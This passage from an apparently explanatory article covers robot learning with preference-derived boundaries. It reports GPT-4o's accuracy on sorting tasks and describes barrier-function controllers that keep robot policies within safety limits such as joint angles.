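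Chen and colleagues have tested only parts of this, without a robot policy. GPT-4o stood in for the robot in three tasks: sorting books, laundry and stationery. Over five trials per task, using boundaries raised its accuracy from 20% to 75% for books, from 56% to 75% for laundry and from 37% to 67% for stationery. The correct boundary was always among the five suggestions.

Checking the threshold was harder. GPT-4o could write code that gave a well-placed book a lower cost than a misplaced one, but not code whose result was negative for allowed placements and positive for forbidden ones. Costs learned only from comparisons have the same problem. Checking the threshold is easy for a joint angle because, once the person has confirmed the 10°, a program can subtract it from the sensor reading.

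A policy that receives the boundary as an input can still cross it. To enforce the limit, an engineer could turn the same feature and threshold into a barrier function and use it to filter the policy's commands. *Safe and Steerable Geometric Motion Policies for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (Wu, Bonalli and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller whose barriers hold regardless of what a higher-level policy commands. In simulation, an arm hit an obstacle in 11 of 50 runs without the barrier and in none of 50 with it. On hardware, the controller ran an arm and a four-fingered hand with 23 joints in total and grasped household objects in 111 of 120 attempts. These results don't include a test of joint-angle limits.

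If the policy learned to throw with the finger at 18°, a filter that keeps the finger within 10° will cut the movement short, and the ball may miss. The engineer should therefore keep the filter on during training, so that the policy learns a throw that works within the limit. Preferences are then needed only to choose among throws that stay within 10°.
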